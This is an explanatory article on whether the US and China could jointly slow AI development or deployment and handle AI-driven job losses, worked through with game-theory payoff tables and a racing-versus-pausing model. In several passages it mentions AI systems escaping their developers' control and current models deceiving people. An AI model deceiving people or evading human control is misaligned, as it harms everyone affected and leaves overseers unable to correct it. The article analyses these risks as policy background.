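# Great-power coordination on the pace of AI deployment and on AI-driven job losses

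## What rival states could coordinate, and why the question has arisen

Great powers coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI) when rival states, above all the United States and China, adjust their AI policies on the understanding that the others will do the same. They can do this with or without a treaty. They could coordinate on how fast AI advances and spreads, how to treat the workers it displaces, and which uses are too dangerous for either side to risk. Economists, political scientists and officials disagree about whether the two governments have reasons of their own to coordinate, and about how much their rivalry prevents them from doing so.

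The disagreement reached heads of government in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company withheld it from the public. ChinaFile's editors, in *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among China specialists, say they think the model frightened a hands-off Trump administration into talks with Beijing. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several competing firms backed the call (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

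AI-driven job losses are also a concern in both countries. A ChinaFile contributor describes pressure on entry-level office work in China, where young people already struggled to find jobs. China Daily (2026) cites San Francisco's chief economist, Ted Egan, who considers AI displacement a key factor in recent job losses. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI during their trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that the two presidents agreed in November on "minimum guardrails" for AI, shortly after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China.

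### Pace, workers and dangerous uses

"Slowing AI down" can mean slowing development or slowing deployment. The pace of development is how fast companies train more capable models. The pace of deployment is how fast firms and governments put existing models to work, including in place of people. If Washington and Beijing both halted the training of new frontier models, the most capable of their time, they would reduce the danger from future systems. But an insurance company could still buy an existing model, use it to process claims and dismiss its claims staff. Mythos is the opposite case, in which development moved ahead while most firms had no access to the result.

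Most public proposals concern AI development. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Job losses, however, depend primarily on deployment. Slower development could limit job losses over time, since stronger models can take over tasks that weaker ones cannot, but a ban on the models of 2030 would do little to help a government worried about next year's redundancies.

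The two countries also have different things to lose from limits on AI. American firms hold a narrow lead at the frontier, according to ChinaFile's editors, while Chinese firms are arguably ahead in industrial deployment and in adoption across poorer countries. A cap on development would therefore restrict the United States in its area of strength, and a cap on deployment would do the same to China.

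Transition policies are measures that help workers through displacement, such as income support, retraining, notice periods or limits on dismissal. A court in Hangzhou applied one such limit when it ruled against a company that had dismissed a quality-control supervisor on the ground that AI could do much of the job. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) gives part of the reason a foreign rival matters to these policies: firms keep the productivity gains from automation and leave the costs of displacement to workers, households and public budgets. If a government makes employers pay those costs, they may move the work abroad, which economists call leakage. Retraining funded by general taxation carries much less of that risk, so a state can adopt it whatever its rival does.

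Destabilising uses of AI are those that raise the risk of a war or crisis that neither side wants. The standard example is letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, warns that accidents are also a danger, because a rival with little time to investigate could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate act. Both countries could accept limits on these particular uses and still train and sell AI as fast as they liked.

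### Forms of coordination

The loosest arrangement is parallel restraint, in which both states hold back for domestic reasons, without an agreement. This is not strictly coordination. China has issued dozens of regulatory documents on generative AI, and the Trump administration has introduced voluntary oversight of new models for 30 days before release. Neither government acted as a concession to the other, and either can reverse its policy without breaking a promise.

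Exchanging information is slightly more demanding. Stan (2026) reported such a step in September in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and a working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing and restrictions to pace frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing yearly confidential disclosures about high-consequence systems and advance notice of large training runs. The disclosures would leave out algorithms and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) so that neither side would have to give away its technology.

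In a political declaration, governments state publicly what they will or will not do, with no means of inspection. The American and Chinese presidents made one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even that short text took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

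A verified agreement adds ways for each side to check that the other complies. It takes the most negotiation and intrudes furthest on commercial and military secrets, but it requires the least trust between the governments. How much trust they need depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes.

### Three games, three kinds of advice

Political scientists describe such rankings with simple games. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to show restraint or race. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

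In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Goodwill does not help, because A gains by racing even when it is certain that B will hold back. A government in this position should not slow down alone and should put little weight on a declaration.

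A state can try to change the situation it faces. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a standard account of how states cooperate with no authority above them, points to repetition. If two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly, each can answer restraint with restraint and racing with racing, and the prospect of losing future cooperation weighs against the immediate gain from racing. This works only if each state can detect what the other did and if one round does not transform the next. Oye's example of a round that does is a surprise attack.

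It is unclear whether rival states could sustain an agreement on AI through the threat of retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. If that is right, the other states may have no chance to retaliate. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass expects the two countries to advance side by side, with neither gaining a decisive edge. In that case, each would still have time to respond if the other broke an agreement.

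The trust game, also known as the stag hunt or assurance game, differs in one respect: each state's best outcome is now mutual restraint.

| Trust game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a trust game, A races only because it fears that B will. If the numbers measure how much A values each outcome, and A puts the chance that B restrains itself at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation makes racing the better choice at every value of *p*. A state in a trust game should therefore reassure its rival by explaining its intentions, giving notice of training runs, and letting the rival see enough to believe what it is told. Information and declarations can make restraint more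 likely here, and penalties matter less.

Deadlock is a game in which at least one side prefers the race even to mutual restraint. In the version below, both do.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, the parties prefer to race, so no treaty can give them a better outcome, even with inspectors and hotlines. A government that recognises deadlock should stop bargaining over pace, prepare to compete, and look for another subject on which interests overlap. It might also try to change its rival's mind about the stakes. Oye recalls that American negotiators used the nuclear arms talks of the early 1970s to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction.

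The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how beliefs about risk can turn deadlock into a dilemma. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely, which is deadlock. Over the whole race, however, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, both would be better off with mutual safety, although unsafe play still earns more in any single round.

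A deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma look the same from outside, because the two states race in both. Oye advises anyone who observes conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the states failed to achieve a common interest. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, is more sceptical and considers the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt usually inadequate as models of conflict between states. The tables are best used to make a government's assumptions explicit, but they cannot show which assumptions are true.

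The same payoff table need not apply to every subject. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Washington and Beijing could be deadlocked over the pace of development and still face a trust game over nuclear command.

### Relative gains

Rival states care about how they compare with each other as well as about their own gains. Grieco, Powell and Snidal, in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, summarise the realist claim that fear of others' greater gains often hinders cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this concern as a formula for the AI race: a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the intensity of the rivalry.

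The same subtraction can turn the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. If each state values an outcome at its own score minus half its rival's, mutual restraint falls from 4 to 2, while racing against a restrained rival falls only from 3 to 2.5 and becomes the best outcome. A mutual race is then worth 1, and restraint against a racing rival is worth −0.5. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once ψ, the share of the rival's score that each state subtracts, passes one third. When ψ reaches 1, each state counts its rival's gain as an equal loss of its own. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both worth zero, so the states have nothing to bargain over.

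How much this harms the prospects for coordination depends on the underlying game. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for rank impedes cooperation between two rivals, but matters much less if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. In the trust game above, mutual restraint remains each side's best outcome if ψ is below one third.

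### Who the players are

The tables' largest simplification is that they treat each country as a single decision-maker. Private firms train most frontier models and sell them across borders, sometimes against the general direction of their own government's policy. People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) points out that when the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in autumn 2026, Microsoft was already offering one of DeepSeek's models to its customers. Washington or Beijing can keep a promise to slow development only to the extent that it controls such companies. Firms also compete within each country, so a company may want a limit that binds its competitors even when its government does not want one.

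Other states adopt the models, regulate them or offer to mediate. They can weaken an agreement between the United States and China by hosting work that the two countries restrict, and Oye expects cooperation to become harder as the number of parties grows. Some outsiders may instead give the two countries a reason to cooperate. Patricia M. Kim argues in the Brookings collection that Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue states and terrorist groups.

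### Four positions

There are four main positions on what the two governments should do. The first is that rivalry rules out slowing down. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that US restraint would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and China has the same fear in reverse. Roussel and colleagues defend the opposite view, that mutual restraint on development serves each rival once both take the danger of losing control of advanced AI seriously enough. Others want governments to coordinate the pace of deployment and the policies for displaced workers, because competition pushes firms to automate at a cost they do not bear and puts any state that restrains them on its own at a disadvantage. The fourth position is that the two countries should agree on the most dangerous uses and failures of AI and leave its pace to competition. ITIF's *China, US Can Compete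 and Cooperate on AI* (2025), for example, proposes joint safety research and incident reporting.

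## The case that rivalry rules out slowing down

The argument against slowing down is about power. Its holders reason as follows, and they can apply the reasoning to development and deployment alike:

1. A state that uses AI widely grows richer and militarily stronger.
2. Power is relative: a state's security depends on how its strength compares with its rival's.
3. The rival will not hold back.
4. If the rival promised to hold back, nobody could rely on the promise.
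5. A state that restrains itself therefore hands power to its rival.

People can accept this argument and still believe that AI is unsafe or will hurt workers badly, as long as they think falling behind would be worse. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington in AI talks with China, openly ranked the risks this way in a speech in New York in June 2026. He called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). He placed it above worries about safety or unemployment, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

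### Why falling behind would matter

If AI lets the same workforce produce more, the state can collect more tax and spend more on its armed forces. AI also adds to military strength directly. If a state has a model like Mythos before its rival does, it can search the rival's networks for weaknesses and repair its own first. In September, Bessent drew the extreme conclusion that if China pulled far enough ahead on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

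Because power is relative, a state can gain from AI and still lose power to a rival that gains more. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that adopts AI faster grows at 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 2. After twenty years the slower economy has grown by almost half, but the faster one is about 22 per cent larger, so its government can outspend the other on weapons. A government that expects a confrontation would not accept this, though one that cared only about its citizens' living standards might.

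A treaty could in principle stop both sides from racing, but software is easy to copy and hide, and it is uncertain how well either side could monitor the other. Each government also has reason to suspect the other of bad faith. On 8 September 2026, American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from American models. The agencies thought Beijing might have known, according to the Taiwanese news report *若AI競賽中國贏了！貝森特：美國將沒有明天、一切不再重要* (魏, 2026). Beijing regards American limits on chip exports as an attempt to hold China back.

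A Chinese negotiator would also have to ask whether any American commitment could outlast the next election. Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's directive on AI oversight (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

### What the two governments are aiming for

Each side can cite the other's published plans as evidence that its rival will not slow down. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued opinions on an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. The targets are more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

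These figures refer to the "penetration rate" of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks) and new-generation intelligent terminals (devices with AI built in), not to the share of firms in key sectors that will use AI. Household purchases of AI-equipped phones could therefore help to meet the target even if local factories automate nothing. Even so, these are national deployment targets with dates. They also continue an older ambition. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that in 2017 Beijing set out to become a global AI leader by 2030.

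In the United States, Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. In July the administration published America's AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan sets no numerical target for adoption, but it identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations as a bottleneck and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It also asks defence and intelligence officials to keep comparing how far American and rival security services have adopted AI.

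Washington also wants the rest of the world to adopt American AI. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan describing the goal as maximising the worldwide use of American models on American hardware. Every foreign customer who chooses a Chinese model is a loss by that measure.

These plans are weaker evidence than they seem that a government wants a race, because a government that expected a race but would have preferred to avoid it would also publish such a plan. Chinese authorities have also limited some uses of AI that displace workers, which fits poorly with the view that China never holds back.

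### "The Chinese won't pause"

At a public event on 8 September 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. A pause had by then become a political issue in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate halt to AI development the week before, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned the day Bessent spoke with a public warning about the technology. State lawmakers were also introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace. Because companies use data centres to train and run models, such restrictions can slow both development and deployment.

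Taken literally, the remark means that the United States cannot pause because China will not, which implies that it could pause if China did. The Center for American Progress sees this as a possible opening, though it acknowledges that Chinese cooperation might change nothing.

Other statements from the administration are less conditional. In May Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he argued that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead" (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Trump told reporters in September that the country was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. A government with that aim has good reason to keep racing even if China stops, because its lead would then grow. Bessent's September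 remark is consistent with a trust game, but wanting to stay ahead whatever China does is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. If that aim governs American policy, a Chinese promise of restraint would not be enough to change the policy.

The US government has nevertheless restricted its own companies without waiting for China. Garekar reports that in June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI. The ban applied to the release of finished models and was too short to show the drawbacks of a long halt. But the officials who imposed it evidently thought some delay was worth accepting when the danger was specific and close.

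The position also allows for talks, since the US and Chinese governments could exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release without slowing down. In November Bessent said he expected such an exchange, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to care at least as much about who uses AI most widely as about who builds the most powerful model, the focus of most public talk of an AI race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that past industrial revolutions shifted economic leadership to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, most thoroughly, even if others made the key inventions. Ding disagrees with the common explanation that rising powers dominated an important new industry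 and collected the profits. In Ding's view, general-purpose technologies matter most because they eventually improve work in almost every industry, though the benefits take decades to arrive because firms have to reorganise around them.

In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the foremost economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, and to an education system that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it failed to do so because Americans used computers across a much wider range of industries.

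If AI follows this pattern, the pace of deployment is part of great-power rivalry. A government might introduce an automation tax (a charge on each task or job handed to a machine) purely to protect its workers from job losses. But if the tax slows adoption and the rival has no such tax, the government also gives up some of its future power. Someone who accepts both Ding's theory and the relative view of power will therefore regard slower deployment as a concession to the rival, however good the domestic reasons for it. China's AI Plus looks much like a programme for diffusion, and it addresses a weakness Ding had earlier identified, that China was better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

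The theory lends much less support to the claim that a country cannot pause *development*. If power comes from decades of adoption, a country could stop training frontier models for a year, let its firms keep adopting existing ones, and lose little. Even a one-year delay in adoption would lower output by only about 1 per cent in the growth example above, provided the country then grew as fast as its rival. Ding's emphasis on skills also suggests that some transition policies, such as retraining, could help a country compete.

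The claim that a short pause in development would be disastrous therefore depends on a different theory, in which a small lead quickly becomes a large one. The usual mechanism is AI that helps to build its own successors, for which steam engines and machine tools offer no close precedent. AI might also do some of the work of the engineers on whom diffusion used to depend, which could make diffusion much faster than the decades it took in Ding's account. Historical evidence alone is not enough to tell which theory fits AI.

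### Does giving up regulation buy security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, takes the rivalry as given but questions whether a state becomes more secure by dropping its safety rules to move faster. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes the three assumptions it depends on: that a lead gained through speed lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the oversight would have done.

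Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. In 2026 Bessent estimated that the United States was three to six months ahead, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Abiri concludes that such a brief advantage cannot justify a lasting loss of safety. Someone who favours racing can use the same figures to argue that a six-month pause would wipe out the lead. The two sides disagree about how much a few months matter, which is a great deal if the first state to reach some threshold can shut the others out, and rather little if Ding is right.

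Abiri also argues that good regulation can help innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty for firms and investors. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental law, where one review found that effects on competitiveness were generally small. If the same holds for AI, a government could regulate without slowing down, and people who care about the race would have no reason to object. But this does not support slowing down, because evidence about rules that cause little delay cannot show that a country could adopt a rule whose whole purpose is delay, such as a compulsory wait between training runs, without falling behind.

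The security argument is a stronger objection to racing. Abiri lists cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that people cannot control. A lead over China would not protect Americans from a terrorist's pathogen or from an American model that had escaped its developer's control. Relative-gains reasoning undercounts such shared losses. With ψ again as the weight on the rival's score, a disaster in which each state loses *L* lowers each one's result by only (1 − ψ)*L*, which is zero when ψ is 1. No sane government would treat a shared catastrophe as no loss, so even a committed rival has to give some weight to absolute losses. Supporters of racing can answer that a state should deal with specific dangers as they appear and otherwise keep going, much as Washington did with Mythos 5. That answer works only for dangers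 that officials notice in time and can still reverse.

Abiri's explanation of why the Regulation Sacrifice persists fits recent events less well. The article partly blames technology companies that want freedom from oversight. But Amodei and rival chief executives wanted a slowdown in September 2026, and the president refused. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to protect an established firm from newer competitors. Companies can evidently have commercial motives for supporting either side, so those motives are a poor guide to whether the argument is sound.

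### One prize or different ends?

Another objection is that the two countries want different things from AI. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, contrasts a few American giants pursuing a transformative superintelligence with hundreds of smaller Chinese companies that build products for immediate use, especially in robotics. According to Werbach, the Trump administration treats AI as a race with a finish, whereas Xi Jinping's call for China to "take the lead and win advantages" suggests a competition that goes on indefinitely.

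Kulacki relies heavily on one unnamed Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo, and acknowledges that the large Chinese companies also pursue artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and the White House accused Chinese companies of copying American systems to catch up.

Even if the contrast is accurate, it removes only part of the case for racing. It undermines the belief that one country will win the race and take everything, but not the claim about relative power, since two states can pursue different ends and still threaten each other with what they acquire. On Ding's theory, a China that cared only about practical uses would be the more formidable rival in the long run. Different ends do leave room for bargaining, because each side may be willing to give up something that the other values more.

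### A prediction that each side helps to make true

Whether a rival country will stop depends partly on what one's own country does. Suppose two governments in a trust game each put the chance of the other's restraint at 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent needed to make restraint the better choice. Both race, and each lowers its estimate further when it sees the other racing. Although both would have preferred mutual restraint, each now has what looks like proof that it was never possible.

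In some AI diplomacy, each side makes its own restraint depend on the other's. Bessent cites China's refusal to pause as the reason for America's. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television insisted in a post that Washington first prove that any rules would bind its own companies, according to the Center for American Progress. Trying to win the race may also strengthen the rival. Kulacki notes that some analysts think American technology restrictions sped up Chinese progress by forcing the country to rely on itself, though nobody can know how China would have developed without them.

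The objection has no force if the game is a deadlock, because each state would then race whatever it believed about the other. In a trust game, racing never tests the prediction, because Washington learns only how China behaves when America races, not how it would respond to restraint. Supporters of racing reply that the state that tries restraint is the one that suffers if the experiment fails. That is a serious argument against a long halt by one country alone, but a much weaker one against a conditional offer, in which Washington would pause for a fixed period only if Beijing did too. The United States would lose no time if Beijing refused, so the danger is that Beijing would accept and then cheat.

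## The case that mutual restraint serves each rival

Supporters of mutual restraint doubt the racing argument's assumption that the winner gets something worth having, because a state could win by building an AI system that nobody can direct or stop. Losing control of it would harm the state that built it as well as its rival. If the danger is serious enough, each government has a selfish reason to hold back as long as the other does too. The argument applies to the pace of development and not to deployment, since the danger comes from training ever more capable models.

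In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues put the argument into a game-theory model to answer critics who accept that a moratorium on superintelligence might leave everyone better off but say that each state would still gain by breaking it. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which had called for such a prohibition, so they are not neutral, though anyone can check the formulas.

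### How the model works

Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. For either state the contest can end in three ways: it wins safely, its rival wins safely, or an uncontrolled system ruins both. Four quantities determine which choice pays:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead in computing power, research and economic resources. It is 0 when the two states are equal.
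- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser does just as well.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the same scale. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ works more like luck. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chances.

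A pause in this model does not mean giving up on superintelligence. A pausing state develops it slowly and with full precautions, and causes no catastrophe if it wins. A racing state gains speed but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Let *s* be a state's own level of safety and *r* its rival's, with 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. The state's expected payoff is then:

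chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + chance of losing × [*r*(1 − W) − (1 − *r*)C]

C appears in both brackets because a catastrophe hurts a state whoever caused it.

### A worked example

Take two equal states, a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)), which is 82 per cent. Suppose C is 1, so that a catastrophe is as far below a safe defeat as victory is above it. One state's payoffs are:

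- Both pause: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50.
- It races and the rival pauses: 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) + 0.18 × 0 = 0.57.
- It pauses and the rival races: 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × (−0.15) = 0.06.
- Both race: 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) + 0.5 × (−0.15) = 0.28.

The same steps with other values of C and W give the rest of this table.

| | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
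| **C = 1, W = 1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| **C = 3, W = 1** | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| **C = 10, W = 1** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |
| **C = 1, W = 0.7** | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

When C is 1 and the winner takes everything, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, a state does best by matching its rival's choice, so the game is a trust game. When C is 10, a state does slightly better by pausing than by racing, even if its rival races.

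Reducing the prize can have the same effect as increasing the danger. If C stays at 1, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

When the danger is greater, a state also needs less trust in its rival to justify restraint. At C = 3, a state should pause if it sees at least a 48 per cent chance that its rival will pause, but at C = 5 a 20 per cent chance is enough.

### Four outcomes

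Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, which is the trust game, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses while the state behind it, the laggard, races to overtake.

Two thresholds separate these worlds. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost from racing, with *s* at 0.85. A state prefers to join its rival's pause once C exceeds

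W(1 − e^(−B))Q/(1 − *s*) − 1.

It prefers to pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds

*s*W(e^B − 1)Q/(1 − *s*) − 1.

| Case | Joins a rival's pause once C exceeds | Pauses against a racing rival once C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| **Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| **Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2** | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| **Front-runner, Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1** | any value | 1.35 |
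| **Laggard, Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 3.56 | 16.38 |

When the rivals are equals, the thresholds for joining a pause are low. Most people would probably consider human extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as winning a geopolitical contest is good. If governments shared that view and believed the 15 per cent figure, they would already be in Trust or Safe Harmony.

The incentives change when one state has a clear lead. In the last two rows, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states behave alike. It has little to gain from cutting corners, and once C passes 1.35 it pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it does so until C reaches 3.56, so the result between those two values is Subversion.

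In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States is far enough ahead to slow AI progress by itself. Under the model, it could do so if its lead were large and its leaders were sufficiently afraid of losing control. But the same lead would give China more reason to race. American export controls on chips may therefore make restraint easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

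Governments can influence W through what they say they will do with a victory. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), amounts to announcing that W is 1. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) recommends that Washington instead reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese government's authority.

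### Earlier accounts of the race

Roussel and colleagues build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first formalised a race to the bottom on AI safety. In the 2016 model, competitors can choose any level of safety, and the harm from a catastrophe never exceeds the value of victory. That model has counterparts of Safe Harmony and Preemption. Trust and Subversion appear only when Roussel and colleagues limit each state to two choices and allow the harm to exceed the value of victory (C > 1).

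Armstrong and his co-authors also found that competitors take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, which complicates the usual advice to share information. A government may speed up if it learns that its rival is close behind, but may feel able to wait if it learns that its rival has stopped a training run.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. As Roussel and colleagues summarise their argument, the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because racing raises the danger of both great-power war and losing control. In the 2026 model, by contrast, restraint is sound only for some values of C, W, Δ and σ.

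The newer model's formula omits the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues explain how a race could lead to one. Governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon might also be quicker to attack in a crisis. Including these dangers would make racing less attractive. But Rendall and colleagues also cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. A state that lost the race could then still deter an attack, so W would be well below 1, which also favours restraint.

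### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The 15 per cent risk is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but chose a higher figure because their definition of catastrophe includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale.

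Lowering the risk to 5 per cent, with equal states and W = 1, raises the threshold for joining a pause from 1.59 to 2.93. Even this result rests on an assumption that favours restraint, because the formulas tie speed to risk and a safer race is therefore slower. If the race kept its original speed at the lower risk, the threshold would be 6.77. Two governments may also disagree about the risk, and the one that considers it small will race.

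The model leaves out the benefits that delay would postpone. Each state has the same chance of winning whether both race or both pause, and the only difference is that racing adds danger. Both therefore always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so the formulas rule out deadlock from the start. A government that wanted the benefits of superintelligence soon might prefer a mutual race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and each year of delay would postpone those cures.

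It also matters whether a pause would make AI safe. Roussel and colleagues assume that it removes the risk completely. Amodei claims only that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study such behaviour.

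A model that offers only racing or pausing leaves out smaller forms of cheating. In the worked example with C = 3, a state gets 0.50 from a mutual pause and 0.33 from racing at a 15 per cent risk. But if it ran a 3 per cent risk while its rival paused completely, it would get 0.51. C would have to reach 4 to remove the gain from every small cut in safety. An agreement might therefore prevent an open race but still erode as each side slightly reduced its precautions, which inspectors would find harder to detect.

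Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states are not single actors. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies as facing a dilemma of their own. Roussel and colleagues also expect adding more states to shrink the range of values in which a pause is rational.

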